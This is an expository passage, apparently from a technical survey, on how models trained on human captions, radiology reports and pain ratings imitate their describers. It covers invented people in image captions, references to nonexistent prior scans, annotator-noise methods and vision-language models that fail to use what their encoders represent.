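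A model can also exaggerate a pattern in its training captions. Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, counted COCO captions that mentioned only women or only men. People wrote 46.6 captions about women for every 100 about men, while a standard captioning model wrote 26.5.

The way a model chooses its words can by itself exaggerate a pattern in human captions. Suppose 70% of people write "man" for a certain kind of snowboarding photo, and a model has learned that proportion exactly. If it always outputs the most likely word, it will write "man" for every such photo.

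*Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026) found a much larger mismatch. It introduced NOBODY-Bench, which tests how often models mention people who aren't there. The benchmark has 664 images without people, some of which the researchers made by digitally removing an object or a person from a photo. About ten people captioned each image, and both they and the models had to guess in one sentence what might be happening.

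The human captions mentioned a person 12.5% of the time. All 22 open models did so more often, at rates from 18.1% to 65.2%, with an average of 48.8%. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon each mentioned a person in more than half their captions. Agreement with the human captions fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and again to GPT-6 Astra, so newer models didn't necessarily caption more like people.

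Some of these mentions only imply a person, as in "ready for guests". But on average, about 34% of the open models' captions explicitly described somebody as present, compared with 6.5% of captions written by people.

Models and people also mention absent people in different circumstances. The most typical human caption mentioned a person for only 39 of the 664 images. Most of those 39 images contained a hand or person that the dataset's labels had missed, a picture of a person, or an object that suggested an owner, such as a child's tricycle. Models more often invent someone to use the objects in the scene, as in "someone is preparing a meal". On average, they mentioned a person in 73% of scenes with tools but only 23% of scenes with animals, while the human rate was about 13% regardless of the objects.

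These models therefore imitate the people who captioned the images only imperfectly. Always choosing the most likely wording doesn't easily explain the difference, because it would tend to make a habit that people show 12.5% of the time even rarer. However, the models didn't learn from these captions, and their developers trained them on much other data. Madinei and colleagues suggest that first-person photos and videos might be responsible, but they haven't tested this.

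The models often seem able to detect that the extra person doesn't belong. Madinei and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B choose between a human caption and its own. It chose its own 57.7% of the time when neither caption mentioned a person, but 23.5% of the time when only its own did.

The researchers used such judgments as training data. Eight models captioned photos twice, once as usual and once without mentioning people, and then judged their own captions. After training on 5,844 of the resulting pairs, the 22 open models mentioned absent people in about 10% of captions. Their agreement with human captions didn't change for images with visible people.

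Training can make a model agree more with human describers overall while reporting slightly less of what is in the image. In 16 of the images, taken from only six scenes, a person or part of one was visible although the dataset listed nobody. The share of model captions that mentioned this person fell from 96.0% to 84.9% after training.

### Modeling the scene and the describer separately

Instead of changing the captions, a developer can build the describer into the model. Misra and colleagues did this for single words. Let x be a photo and let y be 1 if a bicycle is present and 0 if not. The probability that people mention a bicycle is then:

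p(mention | x) = Σ_y p(mention | y, x) p(y | x)

The factor p(y | x) is the probability that something is in the scene, and p(mention | y, x) is the probability that a person mentions it. If a bicycle is present with probability 0.9, and people mention it 30% of the time when it is present and never when it is absent, then a caption mentions a bicycle with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. An ordinary classifier learns only the 0.27, which makes it look as if there is probably no bicycle. The two-part model can assign a high probability to the bicycle and still predict correctly that few people will mention it.

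Training works as follows:

1. For each of the 1,000 most common words in COCO captions, a photo gets the label 1 if any of its five captions contains the word, and 0 otherwise.
2. A shared image network feeds two branches. One estimates whether the thing is present, and the other estimates whether people would mention it.
3. The formula combines the two estimates into a prediction of the caption label. The cross-entropy loss on that prediction adjusts both branches, so nothing tells the presence branch directly what is in the photo.
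4. For the first two of four passes through the data, the mention branch stays fixed on the assumption that people mention exactly what is present. It then starts to learn as well.

Misra and colleagues scored the outputs separately against the words in people's captions and against COCO's object labels, which they did not use in training. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a model ranks photos that have a label above photos that don't.

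| Output | Score on 1,000 caption words | Score on 73 kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier trained on captions | 34.0 | 63.7 |
| Presence branch | 35.1 | 66.8 |
| Combined prediction of what people mention | 36.3 | 66.5 |
| Classifier trained on the object labels | – | 76.3 |

As intended, the combined prediction is better at predicting captions, and the presence branch is better at finding objects, though only by 0.3 points. Misra and colleagues think the difference is small because people rarely omit large examples of these 73 kinds of object. The presence branch closes about a quarter of the gap between the ordinary classifier and the one trained on object labels.

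An ordinary classifier with as many extra parameters as the two-part model scored 33.8 on the caption words, so the improvement doesn't come from size. It does depend on giving the mention branch the photo as input. When each word had one fixed mention rate for all photos, the combined prediction scored only 34.3. Whether people mention an object depends on what else is in the photo. For example, they mention a fence between a person and a bear but may ignore one at a soccer game.

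On about 89,000 tagged Flickr photos, the ordinary classifier scored 5.7, while the method scored 11.2 with its combined prediction and 9.8 with its presence branch. But these scores measure how well the outputs match other people's tags, so we can't tell from them whether the model got better at recognizing what was in the photos.

### Why captions alone don't fix the split

Suppose people mention a bicycle in a quarter of photos of a certain kind. A bicycle might be present in half of them, with people mentioning it half of the time. Or it might be present in a quarter of them, with people mentioning it every time:

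0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

Both explanations predict the same captions, so they have the same cross-entropy loss. More photos with one caption each would give a more precise estimate of the 0.25 but wouldn't favor either explanation. If the mention rate can vary from photo to photo, the same ambiguity exists for every photo.

Misra and colleagues' method starts from the assumption that people mention everything present. This probably helps it reach the right answer, as do the limits on what each branch can represent, but neither guarantees it. The object scores would not reveal every mistake either, because average precision depends only on how a model ranks the photos. If the presence branch halved all its probabilities for bicycles, its score would stay the same.

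Researchers who work with unreliable labels have studied the same problem. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) describe each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person writes each label for each true class. They assume that annotators make mistakes independently and that each person's table stays the same for every image. A classifier estimates the true class, the matrix converts that estimate into a prediction of the annotator's label, and the training loss compares the prediction with the label the annotator wrote.

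Even with one fixed matrix per annotator, infinitely many combinations of matrix and classifier fit the labels equally well. Tanno and colleagues choose among them with a regularizer, the trace of the matrix. This is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the annotator's rates of correct labeling for each class. With Â_r as the estimated matrix for annotator r, training minimizes:

cross-entropy + λ Σ_r trace(Â_r)

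The penalty favors the least reliable annotators who could have produced the labels. For example, if people mention half of the bicycles they see and never mention one that isn't there, the probability of a mention is 0.5 for photos that plainly show a bicycle, 0.25 for unclear photos with an even chance of a bicycle, and 0 for photos of empty rooms.

The correct matrix has diagonal entries of 0.5 (mentioning a bicycle that is present) and 1 (not mentioning one that is absent), so its trace is 1.5. A model could also fit the captions with a mention rate of 1 and half the presence probabilities, but that would raise the trace to 2. The trace can't fall below 1.5, because a mention rate under 0.5 would require a presence probability above 1 in the plain photos, and the empty rooms keep the other entry at 1. Penalizing the trace therefore selects the correct matrix.

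The general proof is short. Let A be an annotator's true matrix and Â the estimate, with entries a_ij and â_ij for the probability of writing label i when the true class is j. Let p_ji be the share of images of class i that the classifier assigns to class j. If the model reproduces the annotator's behavior perfectly, then:

a_ii = Σ_j â_ij p_ji ≤ â_ii Σ_j p_ji = â_ii

The inequality requires each diagonal entry of Â to be the largest in its row, meaning people must write "bicycle" more often for bicycles than for anything else. The last step holds because the shares p_ji add up to 1. Therefore, no estimate that fits can have a smaller trace than the true matrix, and the traces are equal only if the classifier is always right. Tanno and colleagues require the same of the true matrix, and with several annotators, only the average matrices have to meet this requirement.

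Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, prove a similar result under weaker conditions. Each class needs at least one annotator who almost always recognizes it and rarely mistakes other classes for it, and at least one image that almost certainly belongs to it. Their proof doesn't require annotators' mistakes to be independent.

They also propose other penalties, including one that rewards the classifier for spreading its answers across the classes. On photos labeled by 59 crowd workers, this penalty reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the trace penalty and 79.6% for a classifier trained on majority votes. In a harder test with five weak machine annotators and 10,000 handwritten digits, it reached 87.2%, compared with 83.1% for majority votes. The trace penalty reached only 64.5%, which shows that a penalty proven to work under certain conditions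 can do badly when those conditions don't hold.

### What several describers can and can't reveal

Several captions per photo can also separate the two explanations of the bicycle data. If half the photos contain a bicycle and two people each mention it in half of those, independently, both will mention it in 12.5% of all photos. If a quarter contain one and everybody mentions it, both will mention it in 25%. Misra and colleagues' labels lose this information because they record only whether any of the five captions contains the word.

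Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, work out how many annotators a yes-or-no label requires. Two annotators provide three measurable rates (how often each says yes and how often both do), but there are five unknowns: the true share of positives and two error rates for each annotator.

If the images fall into two groups with different true shares but the same error rates, there are six measurements and six unknowns. Hanada and Futami show that the unknowns have a unique solution as long as each annotator says yes more often when the true answer is yes. Three or more informative annotators can be enough without separate groups.

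The last condition is needed because a crowd that always reports the truth and a crowd that always reports the opposite can produce the same labels. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), which recovers true labels from two or more human coders, must also assume that the coders' labels tend to be correct.

Hanada and Futami also require that annotators err independently once the true answer is known, and that the chance of an error doesn't depend on anything else about the image that affects the classifier's score. Captions violate both conditions. For example, a small bicycle in the background is easy to ignore, so the people who caption that photo will all tend to omit it. Misra and colleagues got better scores with a mention branch that takes the photo as input, which is also evidence that omissions depend on the image.

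The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes it as fundamentally challenging to separate the true-label function from annotators' confusion matrices when those matrices vary with the image. One approach it covers assumes that each annotator's matrix is fixed except on occasional unusual images. That may suit rare mistakes, but people routinely leave out background objects.

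In the extreme case, everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose half of the photos contain a bicycle. In half of those, the bicycle is in the foreground and everyone mentions it, and in the rest it is in the background and no one does. However many captions a developer collects, a quarter of the photos will have a bicycle in every caption and the rest will have it in none. Perfect describers would write the same captions if only a quarter of the photos contained bicycles. The trace penalty can't help, because the photos with foreground bicycles force the estimated mention rate up to 1.

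*ALIVE* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several data sources, proves how far agreement between sources can mislead. If the majority is wrong on a share w of the items, a source's rate of disagreement with the majority can differ from its true error rate by as much as w. Sources that all make the same mistake show no disagreement, and a source that is right when the others are wrong looks like the outlier.

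Some methods account for mistakes that annotators share. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes one that combines a set of confusions common to all annotators with each annotator's deviations from that set. But a model can often treat a shared mistake as either a common confusion or a fact about the scene, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that this method has not been proven to distinguish the two correctly.

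The people watching the film of the quiet vault all say that the diamond is on the pedestal, so any method that scores them by their agreement will rate them as reliable. Better instructions can get people to mention a bicycle they had ignored, but they can't help someone report a theft that the video doesn't show. Correcting this error requires labels from a source other than the video.

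## X-ray reports and labels taken from patients instead of radiologists

People who label medical images often know things that the image doesn't show. Radiologists compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, and patients know how much their knees hurt. Models trained on radiologists' reports tend to describe changes from earlier scans, even though they were never given those scans. Patients' pain ratings, by contrast, have helped a network find signs in knee X-rays that radiologists' standard grades miss.

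### Why models write about scans they never received

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, examined MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with about 227,000 radiologists' reports. They searched for 18 keywords that often indicate a comparison with an earlier exam, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. Some matches are not comparisons, such as "bony change", which describes a finding. But comparisons are common enough that three report generators trained on real reports all produced them without having an earlier exam.

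Let x be the X-ray the model receives, h the patient's earlier scans and t the report. The radiologist's wording depends on both x and h. The model never receives h, so its cross-entropy loss is lowest when it averages over the histories that patients with such X-rays tend to have:

p(t | x) = Σ_h p(t | x, h) p(h | x)

Suppose that for a group of X-rays showing similarly enlarged hearts, radiologists write "heart size is unchanged" 60% of the time, "the heart has grown" 15% of the time and "the heart is enlarged" 25% of the time. As with the captions for the six cats, the best text head matches these proportions. Its loss is 0.94 nats, compared with 3.46 for a text head that gives "the heart is enlarged" a probability of 0.98 and splits the rest evenly between the other two sentences. If the best text head always outputs its most likely sentence, it writes "heart size is unchanged" for every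 patient in the group, including those with no earlier X-ray.

Here the describer has information that the model lacks, and the loss rewards the model for guessing it. This is the reverse of the vault example, where the predictor knew about a theft that the describer couldn't see. Giving the model the earlier scans would lower the minimum loss from H(T | X) to H(T | X, H), because the model would no longer have to guess whether the heart had grown.

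The habit can also hide what the model did detect. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* that readers can't tell whether a heart is normal from a report that its size is unchanged.

### How common the problem is

Estimates of how often generated reports refer to earlier exams depend on the model and on how researchers count. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) used a keyword search and found such references in 43.0% of generated reports. The same kind of search gave 51.6% for Banerjee and colleagues' original model. Keyword searches tend to overcount, and when a radiologist or radiology resident read that model's reports for 33 of the patients, they found such references in 33% of the reports.

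Some newer models do much better. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models the X-rays of 478 emergency patients, without earlier scans or clinical information. Three radiologists, who didn't know the source of each report, looked for anything that a single frontal X-ray can't show, including comparisons, patient histories, side views and unsupported measurements. They found it in 5.4% to 17.4% of their readings of reports from the four open models, but in only 0.3% for AIRead, a commercial model. The study lists AIRead's developer among its affiliations, though the blind reading limits how much that could have affected the result.

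A model's performance at one hospital may be a poor guide to its performance at another. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tested two models on 22 exams from a Chinese hospital whose data neither model had trained on. Two physicians found unsupported comparisons in 20 of the baseline model's 22 reports and in 9 of the 22 from a new model that also uses retrieved evidence. However, 20 of the new model's reports contained at least one incorrect or unsupported statement. The review was exploratory and not formally blinded, so it is weak evidence about either model's general error rate.

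### Changing the reports or the loss

One remedy is to remove the comparisons from the training reports. Ramesh and colleagues trained a language model to delete them, then retrained a report generator on the edited reports. Deletion works for a sentence like "No change since yesterday", but "heart size is stable" should be replaced with a statement of the heart's current size, which can't be recovered from the sentence. A radiologist and two medical students edited the reports in the test set.

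*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* reports that removing every sentence its search had flagged and retraining the model cut references to earlier exams by 99.8%, but also lowered the model's score for clinical accuracy by 4.0%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that a model trained this way can't make valid comparisons when it does have an earlier scan.

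Deleting some of the references to earlier exams from training reports barely changed how often a model wrote them. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 edit 19,806 reports, but it removed only about 60% of these references, leaving about 1.2 lines per report that mentioned an earlier exam. After further training on the edited reports, their model wrote 1.28 such lines per report, down from 1.34. They conclude that better data alone doesn't solve the problem. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to refer to earlier exams about as often as its training reports did, which is what cross-entropy loss rewards.

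They had more success with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. Here each pair consisted of an original report y⁻ and GPT-4's edited version y⁺ for the same X-ray. If π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy of the starting model, the loss is:

−log σ(β [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) + log π₀(y⁻ | x)])

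The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls when the edited report becomes more likely relative to the original. A reference that GPT-4 missed appears in both reports, so its effects largely cancel. This is probably why DPO worked when ordinary training on the same imperfect edits had failed.

Three versions of DPO reduced the references to between 0.28 and 0.42 lines per report. The version with the fewest references may have lost accuracy as a result. In the 33 cases that experts read, 85% of its reports had a clinically significant error, compared with 64% for the starting model and 64% and 70% for the other two versions.

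Evaluation, like training, can reward a model for mentioning earlier exams. Banerjee and colleagues expected a model that does so often to match radiologists' original reports better, so they also scored their models against edited reports. On one measure of clinical content, the starting model scored slightly higher than all three DPO versions against the original reports but slightly lower than two of them against the edited ones. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

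Li and colleagues change the model's activations while it writes, without retraining it. They compare activations for reports with and without references to the past, extract a direction associated with such references, and shift the activations in the opposite direction. A hospital could switch this off whenever an earlier scan is available. In one model, the method reduced sentences with comparisons from 0.22 to 0.16 per report on MIMIC-CXR. It had no measurable effect on another model with a different architecture, which already made few comparisons.

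They also looked at which parts of the X-ray the model used for particular words. For "endotracheal", the model's attention was concentrated on the windpipe, but for "unchanged" and "stable" it was spread out. This fits the idea that the model was guessing these last two words from habit, although the published examples cover only four words.

### Giving the model what the radiologist had

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, tested the most direct remedy. They trained one copy of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, on single X-rays and another with the information radiologists use, including other views, the reason for the exam and up to two earlier exams where these existed. Then they gave both copies only the current X-ray and searched their reports for 33 words and phrases about change or the past.

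| Section of the report | Trained on single X-rays | Trained with clinical context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings (what the X-ray shows) | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression (the summary and diagnosis) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The second copy could learn that comparisons usually go with earlier exams, so it made fewer comparisons when it had no earlier exam. It still made some, perhaps because parts of the patients' histories were missing from its training data too. The search may also have counted some uses of words like "increased" that didn't refer to an earlier exam.

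Unlike deletion, this remedy preserves useful comparisons. *TALON* (2026) presents a report generator that can use several earlier exams, and its clinical accuracy improved as the number of exams it received rose from one to five. But more history may not always help. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) says that older exams can introduce misleading information, and that most models that take a single earlier exam use the latest one.

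Giving the model extra inputs helps when the describer has information the model lacks, but it can't help with something in the image that the describer overlooked, because the label will still leave it out.

### Training on pain instead of a radiologist's grade

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might cause the difference, or the grade might miss painful damage inside the knee.

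The case study in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* is a network that Pierson and colleagues built to investigate this. They used X-rays of 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each person rated the pain in each knee on a questionnaire, which gave a score from 0 to 100. The researchers trained the network to predict this score from the X-ray, using 2,877 of the people, and tested it on the other 1,295.

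They then asked how much of the difference in pain between groups remained among patients with equally severe disease. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share explained by the grade | Share explained by the network |
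|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the grade, and it explained 87% of the variation in grades. The pain network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, but the grade explained even less, 10%. A close fit to the labels therefore doesn't show that the labels capture what matters. Radiologists assign the grade by looking at the X-ray, so a network trained on grades can learn to reproduce their judgment and ignore whatever they habitually ignore. A patient's pain doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, so a network trained on pain can lower its loss by using any feature of the image that correlates with pain, whether or not radiologists look for it.

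The researchers didn't replace the radiologists' labels completely. To steer the network towards medically meaningful features, they also trained it to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored:

loss = (pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σ_j (feature_j − predicted feature_j)²

Even so, the pain labels led the network to extract information that the radiologists' scores had missed. When the researchers sorted its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, the groups matched the grades for only 49% of knees. The 19 features that radiologists had scored explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, but adjusting for those features didn't weaken the relationship between the predictions and patients' pain.

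### Pain ratings are human reports too

Self-reports are the standard way to measure pain, but a patient's rating can depend on mood, stress and how they understand the questions. According to *Machine Learning and ECG‐Derived Biomarkers for Objective Pain Assessment*, self-reports also depend on how well patients can communicate, and the people treating them can influence the answers. The pain network therefore still predicts a describer, in this case the patient, as the general argument about loss implies.

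Whether this matters depends on whether the biases are related to anything visible in the X-ray. Write the rating as y = f(x) + e, where f(x) is the part due to damage visible in the X-ray and e is everything else. With squared error, the best prediction is the average rating among patients with that X-ray:

E[y | x] = f(x) + E[e | x]

If e is unrelated to the X-ray, the last term is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect comparisons between patients. But suppose Black patients report more pain because of stress, and the X-ray contains subtle signs of race. The network could then use those signs to predict more pain, and it would seem to have found knee damage.

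The researchers checked for this by adjusting for race, income and education. A one-point difference in the network's prediction went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain before the adjustment and a 0.83-point difference after it, so most of the relationship remained. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group.

A network trained without any Black patients still explained roughly 21% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did, even though it had no examples from which to learn that Black patients report more pain. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers credit the diversity of the training data, but some of the improvement could also come from recognizing race, so the 21% is better evidence of overlooked damage than the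 full 43%.

The result also held across hospitals. When the researchers trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, it explained 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. But all the sites belonged to the same study, and the researchers called for tests in independent populations. They also couldn't determine which features of the knee the network used, so radiologists can't yet look for those features themselves.

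## Image and video models whose language half misses what the visual half encodes

Unlike the knee network, models that answer general questions about pictures rarely train on labels that depend on details people overlook. Their visual half may encode how far away a wall is or how a finger bends, but people leave most such details out of the captions used for training.

Researchers can measure what the language half misses by reading a quantity off the visual half's internal numbers, asking the whole model for the same quantity in words, and comparing the results. The answer in words is often much less accurate.

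### Attaching a language model to a visual model

A vision-language model connects a visual encoder to a language model. The visual encoder divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model also works on lists of numbers, one for each word or part of a word, but its lists differ in length and meaning. A projector, usually a two-layer network, therefore converts each patch's numbers into a form the language model can take in alongside text.

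Let E be the encoder, P the projector and x the image. Training lowers the usual cross-entropy loss on a text t, such as a caption or an answer:

−log q(t | P(E(x)), question)

Engineers often freeze E, so that training changes only the projector and the language model. Those two parts together are the text head.

Meta attached a language model in this way to V-JEPA 2, the video model from Xie and Alanwar's test with the ball and the box. Its encoder had learned from video without any text. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes three stages of training:

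1. The projector alone learns from image captions.
2. The full model learns from questions and answers about images.
3. The full model learns from captions of videos and questions about them.

Meta first compared encoders using the same language model and 18 million samples of text paired with images or videos. With its encoder frozen, V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% on seven video benchmarks. The best of three image encoders, which had learned from captions, averaged 49.1%. A larger version with 88.5 million samples and a different language model reached 59.5%, against 56.7% for the strongest earlier model of that size. So a language model can learn to use features learned without text, at least with enough examples.

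The language model receives the encoder's output and nothing from V-JEPA 2's predictor, so it has no access to the forecast.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Can World Models Benefit VLMs for World Dynamics?*, came closer to describing a predictor's latent state. Their DyVA system uses Stable Video Diffusion, which generates video by gradually removing noise from a compressed version of it. DyVA compresses an image, copies the result into the slots for several video frames, runs one step of the generator and takes the activations from the middle of the network. A second encoder, SigLIP, which learned by matching images with captions, processes the same image. Both encoders stay frozen while two projectors and a language model train on about 665,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data, other question and caption datasets, and text-only conversations.

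The video generator worked poorly by itself. When shown a Mars lander and a rover, a version without SigLIP described the layout correctly but called the machines rockets. It scored 63.5% on VQAv2, a test of general questions about images, while the version with both encoders scored 75.4%. Training the generator on the text as well gave mixed or slightly worse results.

DyVA scored 67.1% on spatial relations, compared with 65.0% for a similar model that used only SigLIP, but it scored lower on counting, at 59.5% compared with 62.3%. Although it was trained only on single images, a version of DyVA with a newer language model scored 49.8% on MindCube, which asks about scenes from several viewpoints. GPT-4o scored 38.8%.

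DyVA's training text may do little to teach it to use the generator's forecasts, since LLaVA-1.5's training text rarely refers to what happens before or after a picture. But the rocket mistake has at least two possible causes. The generator may not distinguish rovers from rockets, or it may distinguish them in a form that the language model never learned to use. Determining which is true requires testing directly what the generator encodes, in addition to benchmark scores.

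### Comparing the encoder with the answer

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made this comparison for four image encoders on six tasks. Three of the tasks show a dot in one image and four lettered dots in another, and the model must choose the lettered dot that matches the first. To read the encoder directly, without any training, they compared its numbers for the patch under the first dot with those for the patch under each lettered dot and chose the most similar.

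For depth, they trained a small network to estimate distances from the encoder's output. For art style, they compared statistics of the patches' numbers. For 3D objects, they picked the image whose overall encoding was least like the others. They then asked vision-language models built on the same frozen encoders the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone.

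| Task | Encoder read directly | Answer in words | Answer in words, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point after a change in lighting or viewpoint | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Same part on two similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which of two objects is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Which of two pictures has the same art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
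| Odd one out among 3D objects | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

Guessing gives 25% on the first three tasks and 50% on the next two. On the first three, the model did at most 0.1 points better with the pictures than with a blank image. It also chose each letter about as often as it did without a picture.

The direct method has an advantage on the matching tasks because the researchers give it the dots' locations. A vision-language model has to find the dots and read their letters, which may explain part of the gap.

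Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost by applying their direct methods to the patches' numbers after the projector and after each layer of the language model. The numbers generally remained good enough to solve the tasks, although some results fell sharply in the last layer. Learning a better prompt from 1,000 examples helped only a little.

Finally, they trained the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. It also shifted the model's attention towards the dots and made it choose letters more evenly. Much of the problem therefore lies in how the language model uses the visual information.

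Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy without any training by highlighting the parts of an image that the model's deeper layers already attended to. This helped in four families of models. These models therefore had the evidence available but hadn't made full use of it.

Other failures start in the visual half. *SemVink* (2025) tested pictures with hidden content that people can recognize by zooming out. Models missed the content at full size but recognized it once the researchers shrank the image, probably because fine detail had obscured the overall shape. The language half can also help a weak encoder. When *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) limited how much context the visual features carried, the language model could largely make up for the loss.

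A direct reading can show that information is present, but not that it is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cautions that its own probes of 14 encoders average over the whole image and so could miss information tied to one place.

### What could make the answer wrong

When the encoder has the right information and the answer is still wrong, there are three main explanations:

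- **Imitation.** The text head acts as a human simulator.
- **Missing training.** Nothing in the training text depended on the feature, so the text head never learned to use it.
- **Prior text knowledge.** The language model has learned from text what the answer usually is, and this outweighs the picture.

The same formula explains why a text head imitates human describers and why it doesn't learn to use the angle of a finger if the training texts don't depend on it.

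Imitation probably doesn't explain the results of Fu and colleagues, because people find most of these tasks easy, and a text head that predicted their answers well would get the tasks right. The model made similar choices when the image was blank, which suggests that its language half relied on patterns learned from text, perhaps because it had never learned to compare dots.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, gives good evidence of missing training. The task was to estimate how far the fingers in a photo of a hand were bent. A linear probe on the internal numbers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model, was off by 7.3° on average. The model's best answers in words, given three examples in the prompt, were off by 20.0°. Shkolnikov then trained a small set of added weights on 2,000 photos with correct angles, and the error in words fell to 7.5°. After the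 same training, Gemma 3's error in words was 6.5°, about the same as its probe's.

So little training probably could not have taught the model the geometry from scratch. The recovery was incomplete, though. The retrained models made more large errors than their average error suggests, and their answers explained only 69% to 79% as much of the variation in angles as the probes did. The training also changed the language model's weights, so it did more than connect an existing feature to words.

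### An ostrich with three legs

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied pictures that contradict what a language model would predict. Each of their 197 pairs contains a normal picture and an edited one, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

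People can see the extra leg, so a human simulator and a direct translator would both answer "three". The answer "two" comes from general knowledge about ostriches.

Probes showed that the correct count was often present inside the model. In 49.8% of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer assigned the correct count a probability above 50%, and the figure was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In later layers, the probes increasingly favored the familiar count.

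The researchers also tested which layers affect the answer. While the model processed a normal picture, they replaced its internal state at the end of the question with the state from the edited picture, one layer at a time. They measured how far this moved the model's scores from the familiar count towards the new one. Replacing the state in early and middle layers had almost no effect. At layer 27 of 36, the shift jumped from 0.07 to 0.22, and it reached 0.30 at the output. Even the shift at the output is small, because the edited picture barely changed the model's answer.

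Further training on edited pictures raised accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2% on the examples analyzed. This improvement could mean that the model had lacked training, as Shkolnikov's result might suggest, or that training on correct labels taught it to rely less on its expectations. A better test would keep the visual task the same and remove whatever makes the picture familiar.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide the problem. Zhou and colleagues took RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present in an image, and blurred the images until outlines were unrecognizable. About half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct.

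### Optical illusions and altered illusions

A model can give the standard answer about a famous illusion by repeating what texts say, without measuring anything. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer, and many texts explain that the lines are equal.

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested this by altering ten illusions so that they were no longer illusions. One altered Müller-Lyer figure had lines of obviously different lengths. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of the altered pictures as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the prompt called the picture a visual illusion. They also reported illusions in some of the plain pictures that Ullman included as controls. The test was small, but a person who looked at the lines would not make these mistakes.

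Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, added the control that the ostrich test lacks. They used 27 illusions, altered each one by varying amounts, and made matching pictures without the parts that cause the illusion. A model had to answer two opposite questions correctly, such as whether two circles are the same size and whether they are different. GPT-5 gave these results:

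| | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 91.7% | 4.5% | 87.3 points |
| Matching picture without the illusion | 96.6% | 52.2% | 44.3 points |

GPT-5's drop on the illusion was 1.97 times as large as its other drop. The two should have been similar if it were merely bad at comparing sizes and colors, so recognizing the famous figure made its answers worse. But the second row also shows a substantial weakness that familiarity doesn't explain. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratio was only 0.13, which points to poor visual processing, and Claude Opus 4.1 showed a mixture of both problems. So the same wrong answer can have different causes in different models.

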